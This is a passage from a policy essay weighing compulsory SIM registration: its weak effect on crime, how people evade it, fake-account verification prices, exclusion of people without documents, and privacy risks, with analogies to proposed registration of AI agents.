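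Little evidence has been published on whether SIM registration helps solve crimes, and most of it is discouraging. After the London bombings of July 2005, a group of British police, intelligence agencies and phone companies considered compulsory registration. According to the GSMA's 2013 paper, the group concluded in a confidential report that it "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process". The group also expected compulsory registration to weaken existing voluntary schemes. In 2012 the European Commission asked all member states for evidence that registration helped or could help. The home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, found none that justified a common European rule, either for criminal investigations or for the internal market.

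These judgements came from people who knew how investigations work, and the British group had no obvious reason to reject a useful tool. But the group's reasoning is secret, and Malmström was deciding only whether Europe needed a common rule. Neither said how many cases a registered name had helped, or failed, to solve.

The figures cited in favour of registration don't measure its effect on crime. When Switzerland debated registration in 2003, the politician Doris Leuthard told parliament that 60 to 70 per cent of phone interceptions involved prepaid phones, rising to between 90 and 100 per cent in organised crime cases. This shows that serious criminals liked prepaid phones, but not that they would have registered them truthfully. GSMA noted in 2016 that Australian law enforcement agencies thought people could get round identity checks in shops fairly easily.

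A police force could measure the benefit directly by reviewing a few hundred cases in which officers asked an operator for a subscriber's name. It could record how often the name belonged to the person using the phone, how often a correct name led to a charge, and whether bank records or call data would have identified the same person anyway. Maennig and Wilhelm collected the share of crimes that the police solved in eight of their 12 countries, but used it only to adjust their crime estimates. They could also have used it to test whether retention helped the police.

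### What a better study would compare

A sound study of SIM registration could use the same general approach as the Hamburg study. Countries introduced their rules over more than twenty years, so researchers could compare each new adopter with similar countries that had not yet acted. They would need several years of figures from before each law to check that crime trends were similar in both groups, and they would need to treat countries as the units when calculating margins of error. They could also test the effect of repeals. Mauritius dropped its rule in December 2024, and if registration deters crime, phone fraud there should since have risen faster than in comparable countries.

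A study of SIM registration's effect on crime should separate rules that only require operators to record a name from rules that require them to check it, because averaging the two could hide a benefit from the stricter rules. It should measure that effect from the date operators disconnect unregistered cards, not the date a president signs the law. In Mexico, those dates would have been more than a year apart even if operators had enforced the deadline.

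Victim surveys would measure crime better than police counts. INEGI's *Boletín de prensa núm. 390/13* (2013) estimated that 92.1 per cent of crimes in Mexico in 2012 were never reported or never led to an investigation. Researchers could also compare offences that depend on phones with others that don't. If phone scams fell after a registration law while shoplifting stayed the same, better policing in general would be a less likely explanation. They would also have to count scams on internet apps, or they might mistake displacement, where offenders move to another channel, for a reduction.

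Mexico's current register may allow a more precise test. President Claudia Sheinbaum has defended it as part of her strategy against extortion, according to Vanguardia's *Sheinbaum defiende el registro de líneas de teléfono celular* (2026). In June 2026 the regulator set deadlines for prepaid lines that were still unregistered based on the last digit of their number, according to Forbes México's *Gobierno extiende plazo para registrar líneas telefónicas* (2026). The last digit has nothing to do with whether the owner is honest, so the deadlines were assigned almost at random. If operators cut off unregistered numbers ending in one digit a few weeks before those ending in another, researchers could check whether extortion calls from the first group fell sooner.

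That would depend on operators keeping to a staggered schedule, and the deadlines have already moved. El Imparcial's *Hay 68 millones de líneas registradas; Federación amplia registro hasta diciembre* (2026) reports that people had registered about 68 million lines by late July and that the government had extended the process to December. Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) puts the total at 107.8 million by 5 December.

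Even if the schedule were followed well, the comparison could mislead, because an extortionist who lost a number ending in one digit could switch to another card that still worked. Calls from disconnected numbers would fall and calls from working numbers would rise, so the comparison would show a large benefit even though just as many people were being threatened. Researchers would therefore also have to track the total number of extortion calls, and they would again have to estimate what that total would have been without the register.

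## How people evaded SIM registration, and at what price

An extortionist who loses a phone number can carry on if another is easy to get. The third premise of the argument for compulsory binding is that getting another won't be easy, because borrowing, buying or stealing someone else's registration costs too much. This is easier to test than the effect on crime, because vendors openly sell the use of other people's phone numbers and researchers have recorded their prices.

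### Ways around the register

The most direct method is to pay a nominee, who shows a genuine identity document, registers a SIM card in their own name and hands it over. A fingerprint check doesn't prevent this, because the fingerprint belongs to the person named. If the police later trace a fraudulent call, they find the nominee, who may remember little beyond being paid for a SIM card. People also borrow cards because they have no identity documents.

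In Russia this seems to have happened on a large scale. Business Magazine (2025) reports that in early 2025 almost 25,000 people there each held more than 20 phone numbers, for a total of 6 million. That is an average of about 240 per person. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as running alarms or vending machines that send data over the mobile network, but most of them probably did not.

Since April 2025 Russian law has limited each person to 20 numbers, or ten for foreigners. In early November operators cut off more than seven million lines at once, according to heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp*. By then the authorities had counted 89,000 Russians and 37,000 immigrants above their limits.

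A limit on how many SIM cards one person can register raises the cost per card of using nominees. If a nominee wants $20 for the use of their name (an invented figure), a dealer who registers 240 cards to them pays about 8 cents per card. With a limit of 20 cards the dealer pays $1 per card, and with a limit of three, almost $7. Under the limit of 20, the dealers would also need 300,000 nominees to hold 6 million numbers legally, instead of 25,000, and any of the extra people might talk to the police.

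Instead of finding a nominee, a buyer can get a card that someone has already registered. A shopkeeper or wholesaler registers a batch under one name, real or invented, and sells the cards ready to use. This is easiest where the operator only records the details the shop sends, as most registration rules allow. In 2015 Nigeria's regulator fined the operator MTN for leaving more than five million improperly registered lines connected. In Pakistan's fingerprint drive that year, about a fifth of the cards went unclaimed, though many of those were probably just unused.

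Other cards are registered to people who don't know about them. A criminal who has a copy of a stranger's passport, or enough of their personal data, may be able to register a card in that person's name, so police who trace the card first reach a victim of identity theft. Russians can check online which cards are in their name and forbid operators to issue more, but this protects only those who do it. People can also forge authorization to act for someone else. The first criminal case under Russia's 2025 law on transferring phone numbers concerned a man near Moscow accused of using fake powers of attorney, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (2025).

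Sales agents can evade the identity check themselves. An agent who earns a commission on every activated card has a reason to make up details or reuse an earlier customer's papers. Where the law requires a fingerprint, the agent can tell a customer that the first scan failed and use the second to activate another card. A better database does not help much, because the agent operates the scanner. In Russia, since 6 August 2026, a seller who repeatedly omits or falsifies the handset identifier when signing up foreign customers can be jailed for up to a year, according to Moskva News Agency's *Закон об уголовной ответственности за нарушения при оформлении SIM-карт иностранцам*.

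Using a foreign number may be a simpler way to avoid the national register. A foreigner who wants a Russian SIM card must first record biometrics at a bank, where, according to HSE University, an officer asks them to look at a camera and repeat a sequence of numbers in Russian. Meduza (2025) reports that the process can take several days. Russians trying to get around internet restrictions, by contrast, buy foreign cards and eSIMs through dozens of automated accounts on Telegram. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media puts the average price at $20 a month for about 35 gigabytes of data, and some buyers take a minimal package and use the number mainly to receive text messages. Most of these customers are presumably not criminals, which suggests that the method takes no special skill.

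Some people don't need a SIM card at all. Websites called public SMS gateways display the messages sent to shared, disposable numbers, so anyone can use those numbers to open an account. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80 per cent of the messages in its dataset contained a one-time code. It also found that people were using such numbers to create fake accounts far more than in 2018, with the messages received per year rising from thousands to millions. A fraudster can also approach victims through social media instead of by call or text, in which case he needs a phone number only to open the account, if at all.

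### The Cambridge index of fake account prices

Most large platforms require new users to enter a phone number and then a code sent to it by text message. Vendors sell this step as a service. The buyer picks a platform and a country, then signs up with a number the vendor supplies. The platform texts the code to the vendor's SIM card, and the vendor forwards it to the buyer. The vendor may hold thousands of cards in a SIM farm, equipment that runs many cards at once.

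Researchers at the University of Cambridge, led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track this market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in Science, describes daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten, with four supplying the index at any one time and the rest in reserve. The index's own description, quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, lists five active vendors instead of four. The chosen vendors had to publish their prices and stock and sell verifications of similar quality.

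The averages below cover the year to late July 2025.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Registration rule for prepaid cards |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Identity check, with photo ID |
| Australia | $3.24 | Identity check, with photo ID |
| United States | $0.26 | None |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | None |
| Russia | $0.08 | Identity document required; limit of 20 numbers per person from April 2025 |

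Prices also varied by platform. The worldwide average for a verification was 10 cents for X or Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These are asking prices, and some of what vendors sell doesn't work, so a low average price may partly reflect poor quality. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one big provider and over 90 per cent of the time with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of number. Businesses can buy thousands of virtual numbers cheaply, but many platforms have learned to recognise and reject them. Platforms find it much harder to distinguish a physical card or an eSIM from a normal customer's. If both providers charged the American average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than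 29 cents from the second.

### One card, hundreds of accounts

Even the Japanese price is less than most people would pay for a SIM card, because vendors can reuse each card. Dek says that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that vendors recover its cost through popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out what this does to defences that rely on making each identity expensive. If a card costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account also has a cost *c* of its own, then

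cost per account = *K*/*m* + *c*

when the card is fully used. A platform that assumes one card per account would expect *K* + *c*. Take a $10 card that supports 100 accounts, each with one cent of other costs. The platform thinks that a fake account costs $10.01, but the vendor pays 11 cents. If a registration law doubled the price of an anonymous card to $20, the vendor's cost would rise to only 21 cents.

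This example is invented, and the real effect seems to be smaller. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimates which assume one number per account overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58 per cent of abusive accounts used a phone number shared by at least five accounts.

They suggest limiting how many accounts one number can verify, which leaves the price unchanged for someone who wants a single account. A platform can set such a limit for its own accounts, but a vendor who uses a card once on each of 200 platforms stays within every platform's limit. To notice this, the platforms would have to compare their users' phone numbers.

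### Why Russian numbers were cheap

Russian verifications cost two cents less than British ones, even though Russia requires SIM registration and Britain does not, so an identity rule is not enough by itself to make anonymity expensive. Neither Britain nor the United States registers prepaid customers, yet the American price was more than two and a half times the British one, so other things clearly affect the price a good deal.

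The Cambridge researchers say that fake accounts cost more in countries where SIM cards are more expensive, and they attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to both card costs and photo ID rules. Both countries have expensive cards and strict rules, so their prices alone can't be used to tell how much each factor contributes. A better comparison would use countries where cards cost the same but the rules differ, and the index covers enough countries to make that possible.

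Weak enforcement probably explains much of Russia's position. A law requiring a passport for every card does little to restrict supply or raise the price if a dealer can register 240 cards in one person's name, as some apparently could until 2025.

But Russian numbers may also have been cheap because buyers wanted them less. In September 2024, two months into the Cambridge study, The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Google had restricted the creation of new accounts in Russia, and that users could no longer open them with Russian phone numbers. A number that cannot open a Google account is worth less to a vendor. Many of the vendors also appear to be Russian, judging by their payment systems and grammar, so they may have found cards at home easier to get. We can't tell which of these mattered most from the average price or from the index's stock figures, because plentiful cards and a shortage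 of buyers would both leave vendors with large unsold stocks.

### What happened after Russia's 2025 ban

On 1 September 2025 Russia banned people from giving their phone or SIM card to anyone except close relatives (Meduza, 2025). Individuals face fines of up to 50,000 roubles, roughly $600, and organisations up to 200,000, according to www1.ru's *For insiders only* (2025). Repeat offenders can go to prison for up to a year. According to another Meduza article, the new penalties also cover forwarding a text message with a one-time code, which is the service verification vendors sell.

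The vendors stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers that same month, according to the University of Cambridge. This is the best evidence that enforcement can affect the market, and the ban is a likely cause, given the order of events. Russia had long required identity documents and had capped the number of cards per person in April, yet Russian verifications were still on sale in July. The mass disconnection in November came too late to explain the change in September. On the same day as the ban, Russia also began letting people forbid new contracts in their own names, but this affects only those who choose it.

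The evidence is harder to interpret after October. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that the authorities had told operators to block sign-up codes for Telegram and WhatsApp. In one test, Telegram's codes still reached two of three SIM cards. A shortage of working Russian verifications after that point might mean that vendors lacked cards or that the codes were not arriving.

In February 2026, Artem Sheikin, a Russian official, claimed that improperly registered SIM cards had become much harder to obtain and that crimes using mobile phones had fallen as a result (www1.ru, 2026). He credited the option to refuse new contracts, but the sharing ban and the loss of seven million lines could have had the same effect.

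The ban did not put the vendors out of business either. Those operating from Russia went on selling numbers registered elsewhere. Buyers who needed an account with a Russian number had a problem, but someone who only wanted a fake Facebook account could use a British number for two cents more than the Russian average.

### Britain's ban on SIM farms

Britain doesn't require people to register prepaid SIM cards and has banned SIM farms instead. The University of Cambridge dates the law to April 2025, but the government had only announced the ban by then. The ban became law when the Crime and Policing Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The Home Office published guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), in July, and the fraud minister said in early November that the ban was in force.

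Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, defined as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in turn, to make calls or to send or receive messages. This includes farms that only receive verification codes. A person charged with possession has a defence if they prove they had a good reason, such as running a public transport service or tracking freight. A supplier must take reasonable steps to check that the buyer has a good reason, and must record the buyer's name and address.

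The definition covers only removable physical cards. The government can add other articles by regulation, but unless it does, a vendor can use eSIMs, virtual numbers or a device with four slots. The penalty is a fine, which in Scotland and Northern Ireland cannot exceed £5,000. A farm with 1,000 cards that sold 100 verifications from each at the British average of 10 cents would take in $10,000. An owner in Glasgow could pay the maximum fine from that and have money left over, before counting the cost of the cards and the lost equipment. Courts in England and Wales can set a higher fine, and fraud committed with the farm carries separate penalties.

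The police can find SIM farms without a register of customers. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reports that the operator VodafoneThree identified suspicious activity and alerted investigators, who arrested eight people and recovered the details of more than a million payment cards. Some recent British SIM farms were in ordinary homes.

It is too early to judge the ban's effect on fraud, and the government may struggle to do so later. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the government's plans for monitoring and evaluating this and other measures in the bill "very weak". The Stack reports doubts about how much a British ban can achieve when many scam calls seem to come from abroad. The Cambridge researchers say their index could track the law's effects. If the ban works, British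 verifications should become more expensive than those in similar countries without a ban.

Other rule changes will complicate the comparison. From 18 January 2027, operators must limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go card can send and block numbers they have linked to scams, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. These rules do not apply to WhatsApp and similar services. In a November announcement from the Home Office (2026), a VodafoneThree director said that criminals were increasingly working across digital and social media channels. Fewer scam texts in 2027 could therefore mean that fraudsters had moved to WhatsApp.

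### When a higher price stops a fraud

A fraudster who cares only about money will give up a use of false accounts when

*C* + *pF* > *B*

where *C* is the cost of the false identity, *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what the punishment would cost him, and *B* is the income from one account. The product *pF* is the expected penalty.

The table applies this to the British and Japanese prices, assuming that one use earns $1 per account and another earns $50. The first might be a batch of fake followers and the second a modest scam. The figures show what the fraudster has left before any penalty or other costs.

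| Assumed income per account | With a British number at $0.10 | With a Japanese number at $4.93 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.90 profit | $3.93 loss |
| $50 | $49.90 profit | $45.07 profit |

The Japanese price is high enough to deter a use that earns $1 per account, even if the police do nothing. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would spend $49,300 to earn $10,000. With British phone numbers, the same person would spend $1,000 and make a profit of $9,000.

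For the $50 use, the price hardly matters. If the punishment costs $5,000, the police would have to catch the owner of about one account in 100 at the British price to make the fraud unprofitable, and one in 111 at the Japanese price. A 49-fold increase in the price of a number therefore reduces the share of owners they must catch by about a tenth. They would still need to find the person behind the account, and the name on the register might be a nominee's.

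Penalties can also raise *C* by making nominees more cautious. Under the Russian ban, a nominee who thinks the chance of a $600 fine is one in fifty should want at least $12 extra for lending their name. But the dealer can spread that $12 over all the cards in the nominee's name, and over all the accounts that each card verifies.

All of this assumes that the fraudster needs a Japanese number. If the platform and the victims accept foreign numbers, *C* is the lowest price in any country whose numbers they accept. A fraudster targeting Japanese users could then buy a British verification for 10 cents and again make a 90-cent profit on the $1 use. He would have no reason to break Japan's rules. If he lived abroad, the Japanese police would also have little chance of punishing him.

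The Cambridge researchers found signs of this difference on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. In the country about to vote, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram accounts and 15 per cent for WhatsApp accounts. Users of those apps can see each other's phone numbers, so a foreign country code would look odd in a message about a local election. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered abroad can easily pass as local. X now labels accounts with their country of origin, which could make local numbers more important, but many vendors also sell ways around such labels.

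Registration can therefore make anonymity more expensive if the government enforces it and people need a local number. It then mostly stops people who need many accounts and earn little from each, such as sellers of fake followers. Marlow's owner needed one account to get a lens worth £1,400. Verifying that account would have cost him about £4 at the average Japanese price.

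## Who lost access under SIM registration

Marlow's owner could have paid about £4 to evade Japan's rules. Registration left other people, who had no wish to deceive anyone, without a phone number or dependent on one registered in a relative's name. The fourth premise of the argument for compulsory binding is that the gain outweighs such losses of access and the loss of privacy.

People lose access to SIM cards in three ways. Some have no document the operator will accept. Some have a document, but it or their fingerprint fails the check. Others could pass the check but miss a deadline, and the operator cuts them off.

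### People without an accepted document

About 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half of them are children whose births were never registered. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an ID. Coverage is nearly universal in every region except Sub-Saharan Africa, where it is around 80 per cent. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that 412 million of the 800 million people without ID live in Sub-Saharan Africa.

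In most countries, women are about as likely as men to have an ID, but a few countries have large gaps. In Niger, 43 per cent of women have an ID, compared with 63 per cent of men, and in Guinea the figures are 42 and 52 per cent. In the countries with the widest gaps, 47 per cent of women without an ID say the registration centre is too far away, and 42 per cent lack the papers they need to apply. Women's World Banking points out that getting those papers often requires the ID they are applying for.

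Among adults without an ID, 57 per cent in Guinea, 67 per cent in Tanzania and 79 per cent in Uganda reported difficulty getting a SIM card. About half of Guinea's adults have no ID, so roughly three in ten of all adults there lacked an ID and reported difficulty. The World Bank also says that about 41 per cent of adults without an ID in many developing countries "cannot purchase a SIM card". But the survey asked about difficulty, so this figure probably includes people who eventually got a card.

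Price keeps far more people from having a phone than registration does. In a survey covering Sub-Saharan Africa, 77 per cent of adults without a phone say they can't afford the device. The published reasons don't include missing documents, so the survey can't be used to measure how much registration adds to the problem.

In low- and middle-income countries, 23 per cent of phone owners have a SIM card registered in another person's name. The share exceeds 40 per cent in several countries, including Tanzania, which checks fingerprints at registration. Some people inherited a phone with the card still in it, and others asked a relative who was going to town to buy a card for them.

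Missing documents also don't explain why a smaller share of women than men have a phone with a SIM card in their own name. In South Asia, and in the Middle East and North Africa, nearly everyone has an ID, yet the gap is at least 20 percentage points. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where documents are scarcest, it is only 5 points.

### Refugees

Refugees often have papers, but not the ones SIM registration laws require. *Displaced and disconnected* (Martin, 2019), a study for the UN refugee agency UNHCR, found that identity rules were a significant barrier to getting mobile connections and bank accounts. According to Digital Watch's *Enabling access to connectivity for refugees*, Martin reported that refugees in most cases could not legally buy and activate a SIM card, and that identification was an obstacle in most of the 20 countries studied. Many of those countries also had legal workarounds.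 One remedy is for governments to accept UNHCR-issued documents.

Bangladesh banned Rohingya refugees in its camps from owning SIM cards, citing security. For *Health professionals' perspectives on the impact of COVID-19* (2022), Chowdhury, McHale and colleagues interviewed 13 people who provided or managed services there in 2020. During the lockdown, aid workers who could not enter the camps tried to counsel survivors of sexual violence by phone. One officer's organisation obeyed an order not to call survivors on mobile phones, while others called anyway. Many women had to borrow their husband's phone, which was dangerous if he was the abuser.

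There were obstacles besides the ban. The signal was poor, few women had phones and many had nowhere private to talk. The researchers interviewed no refugees, so the evidence comes only from people trying to reach the refugees.

The effect was milder in Uganda. *Leveraging interactive voice response technology to mitigate COVID-19 risk in refugee settlements* (Klabbers, Muwonge and colleagues, 2023) describes a free COVID-19 information line that worked only with a Ugandan SIM card. Some newly arrived refugees didn't have one, but the line still received 15,465 calls, including some from all 31 settlements. Lacking a phone probably kept more people from calling than lacking a SIM card did. In an earlier survey in the country's largest settlement, 73 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women owned a phone.

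### Borrowed names in Kenya and Tanzania

The fullest account of depending on someone else's SIM registration comes from Luhanga, Sowon and colleagues (2023), in *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration*. They interviewed 72 adults in July and August 2022, 36 in each of two countries, with equal numbers from towns and rural areas. Of these, 25 used only a card registered to someone else, 17 used one and also had a card in their own name, 12 had used one in the past, and 18 never had. The researchers chose people to fill these groups, so the numbers don't measure how common each is.

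The main reason participants used another person's name was that they had no ID. Thirty-eight had none when they got the SIM card. In Kenya, this was usually because they were under 18. In Tanzania, half were still waiting for their ID and the other half had not applied, some because they couldn't spare the time. Applying could take days. More than a third of participants could not complete their application on the first visit, and most reported queuing for hours. One Kenyan farm worker missed three days' work and lost $3.34 in wages.

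Some people who had documents still used another name. Foreigners in Kenya did so because they wrongly believed that only a national ID would be accepted. One refugee could have registered a SIM card, but cards registered to refugees did not work with mobile money, which lets people keep and send money by phone. Four Kenyans with IDs wanted anonymity. Three owed money on small loans and hoped to avoid threatening calls and automatic deductions. The fourth feared ethnic profiling and did not want customers who paid him by phone to learn his name.

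People who used SIM cards registered to someone else ran several risks, mostly involving mobile money. Replacing a lost or blocked card requires the registrant's ID and, in Tanzania, their fingerprint. One participant in Dar es Salaam had to ask a woman 600 miles away to renew the card and send it by bus. Nine participants feared losing access to their card or money. Because the registrant could block the card or take the savings, some users kept little or no money on it. Kenyans had to show the registered ID to withdraw cash, so some split withdrawals into small sums to avoid questions or asked strangers to withdraw for them. Four participants worried that the police would connect them with a crime the registrant had committed.

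The registrant also faces risks. One man had a card in his own name and another in someone else's, and he took out loans on the second so that any default would damage the other person's credit record instead of his. A Tanzanian said the police took in a friend after someone else used a card in the friend's name for fraud. Some registrants had not agreed to lend their names. One participant took an ID from her mother's handbag after her mother refused to share it.

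Even so, Luhanga and colleagues report that participants "overwhelmingly supported" SIM registration, but don't give a count. People thought it made fraudsters easier to trace and made everyone more careful. The man who borrowed at someone else's risk also liked being able to learn a stranger's name by sending a mobile payment and then reversing it. Six participants objected that the rules push people into using other people's names.

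This support deserves weight because three-quarters of the participants had used a SIM card registered in another name and knew the drawbacks. But the study included only people who had a SIM card and used it at least monthly, so it left out anyone who had lost phone access entirely because of registration. Kenya was also re-registering SIM users at the time, and the researchers warn that this may have made some participants afraid to speak freely.

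### When the check fails

A wrong birth date can keep someone out of a register, just as a missing document can. For *Knowledge, Access, and Decision-Making* (2018), Ibtasam, Razaq and colleagues interviewed 41 women and ten men in the Pakistani province of Punjab in 2017. The guard who kept the birth records in one woman's village had written down dates only three months apart for her and her sister. The national database rejected these dates, so she could not get an identity card or open a bank account. She used a SIM card in her sister-in-law's name.

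In a national survey that Ibtasam and colleagues analysed, 97 per cent of male SIM owners in Pakistan had passed the fingerprint check, compared with 92.2 per cent of female owners. Women were therefore more than twice as likely as men not to have passed it. The figures don't separate people whose fingerprints failed from people who never went to a shop.

Families affected women's access at least as much as the fingerprint rule did. All ten men had SIM cards in their own names, while nine of the women used a card in someone else's, even though 83 per cent of the women had identity cards. One woman said her brother did not let her have her own number. Others avoided phone shops because most of the customers were men, and a fingerprint rule makes it harder to send a relative instead. But registration sometimes helped women get cards in their own names. Pakistan allowed five cards per person,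 and men over the limit urged female relatives to re-register the cards the women used.

### Deadlines and disconnections

Disconnection counts are the largest figures for lost access, but also the least clear. In Pakistan's 2015 drive, operators cut off 27 million SIM cards, many of which were probably unused. If nine in ten were unused (a hypothetical share), 2.7 million working lines would still have lost service.

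*The Mexican Government Is Cutting Off Users Who Refuse to Register* (Mark, 2026), an article on an investment blog, said in September that millions of people in Mexico had lost their lines. The word "refuse" implies that they chose not to register, but some may have lacked the right document or not known about the deadline. People registered about 40 million more lines between late July and early December. Some of these people were probably disconnected users restoring their service, but the totals do not separate them from people who registered while their phones still worked, or show how many people lost a number for good.

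Users who register by the first deadline may have to meet later ones. In June 2026 Pakistan's telecoms regulator told people to renew their identity cards before they expired or risk having their SIM cards blocked, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA warns users to update ID records or face SIM blockage* (2026). A Tanzanian ID expires after ten years and costs about $8.50 to replace, whereas a Kenyan one lasts for life. Repeated checks are hardest on people whose SIM is registered to someone they can't reach. One Tanzanian woman in the interview study had registered five times, and none of her SIM cards had lasted more than two months.

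People who lose a line can also lose work. Luhanga and colleagues cite research on poor city residents in Tanzania who kept their contacts on their SIM cards. When the operator deactivated a card, its owner lost the numbers of people who might have told them about a day's labour.

### More identity documents and mobile money

Supporters of SIM registration can reply that it gives people a reason to get documents they need anyway. The best evidence for this comes from Tanzania, where only 24 per cent of people had a national ID before 2020. That year it became the only document accepted for a SIM card, and by December 2022 the authorities had registered about 72 per cent of adults. Participants in the interview study said the rule had increased demand for IDs. Some of the people who queued to keep their phones therefore also gained an ID they could use for jobs, loans and travel.

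The whole rise can't be credited to the SIM rule, though, because the state was also expanding its registration system, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Registration also didn't always produce a usable document, as the authorities had registered 23 million people but made only 11.2 million cards.

Mobile money is a weaker argument for compulsory SIM registration. GSMA opposes compulsory registration but says it can give people access to mobile money and online health and government services. Between 2011 and 2021, the share of people in Sub-Saharan Africa with a financial account rose from 23 to 53 per cent, largely because of mobile money. Providers need to identify their customers, and a registered SIM card saves them a step. But customers can identify themselves when they sign up for mobile money, without everyone else having to register a SIM. Kenya's M-Pesa started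 in 2007, about six years before the country cut off unregistered lines.

The World Bank counts 80 million adults in Sub-Saharan Africa who have a phone, an ID and a SIM card in their own name but still have no financial account. Among the region's adults without an account, 15 per cent say they lack the documents to open a mobile money account. GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* reports that women are no longer catching up with men in mobile money.

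### Who would have trouble registering an agent

No scheme for AI agents has been in force long enough to show whom it excludes, so what follows is inference from the evidence on SIM registration.

People without documents would be the first to lose access. There could be more of them than under SIM registration, because an agent's credential has to work online, while a shop selling SIMs can copy a paper document. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, reports that over 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, lack access to an online digital ID. She also warns that a credential that needs an expensive smartphone excludes the poorest, and suggests alternatives such as printed codes. The 2.8 billion figure probably overstates how many people a credential requirement would exclude from using agents, since a private company could check a paper document,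 as one did with Ruth's driving licence. Many of these people also have no internet access and could not use most agents anyway.

Minors would probably need a parent to act as principal. The parent would be responsible for whatever the agent bought, much as Kenyan parents may be liable for loans their children take out on a SIM card in the parent's name. A migrant might have a valid passport that the local identity company can't check, or a residence permit that expires before the renewal arrives. Migrants may also benefit more than most people from an agent that can fill in forms in a new language.

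Hobby developers and small firms usually have documents, but they would face costs and paperwork. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, even a shopping agent built over a weekend would need federal registration to use a large platform's agent interface. A £2,000 deposit is trivial for a supermarket but could be a month's takings for a market trader. A trader without a registered company might also have to register the agent personally and accept the resulting liability.

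How much these people lose depends on whether they can still do the task themselves. If Ruth could not get a credential, she could still buy her concert tickets on the seller's website and would lose only some time. But if the seller took orders only from agents, she would miss the concert. She might also miss it if the website stayed open to everyone but registered agents bought all the Saturday seats within two seconds.

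Phone rules show how a credential for one service can become a condition for others. From January 2027, WhatsApp and Telegram will stop working in India on devices without an active, registered SIM card, according to The Sentinel's *No SIM, No Service* (2026). Someone who cannot register a card will lose those apps even with Wi-Fi. A law on agents could prevent this kind of loss by requiring essential services to stay accessible to people without an agent. But that would help little if someone reads poorly and wanted an agent because the ordinary website was too hard to use.

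Many people who couldn't register would probably use an agent registered in someone else's name, as they do with phones. A mother might register an agent for her son, or a shopkeeper might register one for a cousin without papers. If the son's agent agreed to pay £1,400 for a lens, the seller would have a claim against the mother. And if nearly a quarter of agents were in someone else's name, as SIM cards are in poorer countries, investigators would learn very little from a mismatch between name and user. They would have trouble distinguishing the student who rented Marlow's owner a verified account for £20 from someone helping a relative.

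## Privacy costs and ways to limit them

Even people who registered a SIM card without trouble lost some privacy, because their details went into a database that thieves could copy and officials could search. Anyone who would speak only anonymously had to find another way or keep quiet. For the fourth premise to hold, the gain must exceed these losses and the losses of access combined. The size of the privacy losses depends mostly on what the database holds and who can open it. Several designs for agent credentials would reduce them, but each makes it harder to find or punish someone like Marlow's owner.

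### What happened to people's data

On 31 August 2022 a user called Bjorka posted an entry titled "Indonesia SIM Card (Phone Number) Registration 1.3 Billion" on Breached Forums, a little-known site. Privacy International, relying on press reports, says the leak revealed national identity numbers, phone numbers and the names of operators. Indonesia has roughly 275 million people, so 1.3 billion records would be almost five per person. Many of the records were probably for numbers that people had stopped using.

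A fraudster with a list that connects phone numbers to identity numbers can call you, recite your identity number and sound like your bank. The same details may also be enough to register another SIM card in your name, at least where the shop records details without checking them. So the leak also weakened the third premise, because it made other people's identities easier to use. Leaked face data would be a more lasting problem than a leaked phone number, because people can hardly change their faces, and this matters more now that Indonesia checks faces at registration. Privacy International quotes a GSMA figure that, around 2020, only 59 per cent of countries with compulsory registration had a privacy or data protection framework, which left more than 60 countries without one.

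The state can also look people up even if no data leaks. In Germany, operators must let the Federal Network Agency search their customer files at any time without the operators noticing. The agency passes the results to the police, courts, customs investigators, intelligence services and the financial regulator, among others. Officials can search with an incomplete name or ask for similar names. According to figures in a court judgment published by BAILII, they consulted 26.6 million data sets in 2008 and 34.8 million in 2015, or more than 95,000 a day. One search can return many data sets, so the number of requests was smaller. No judge has to approve a search, and nobody has to tell the people whose data came up.

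A registry can also outlast the government that set it up. Myanmar cut off unregistered SIM cards in June 2020, and the army seized power in February 2021. In July, the operator Telenor agreed to sell its business there, reportedly along with subscribers' call records and location data. Campaigners feared that the buyer would pass the data to the junta. Privacy International warned that the data, combined with the identity cards and addresses from registration, would make people easier to arrest, but its warning is not evidence that this happened.

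The loss of anonymous speech is harder to document, because people who keep quiet leave no record. The clearest case involves a speaker who was not anonymous, the Tanzanian comedian Idris Sultan. In May 2020 he posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of President Magufuli in an oversized suit. Prosecutors charged him with failing to register a SIM card that someone else had previously owned and failing to report the change of ownership. A court released him on a bond of about $6,550.

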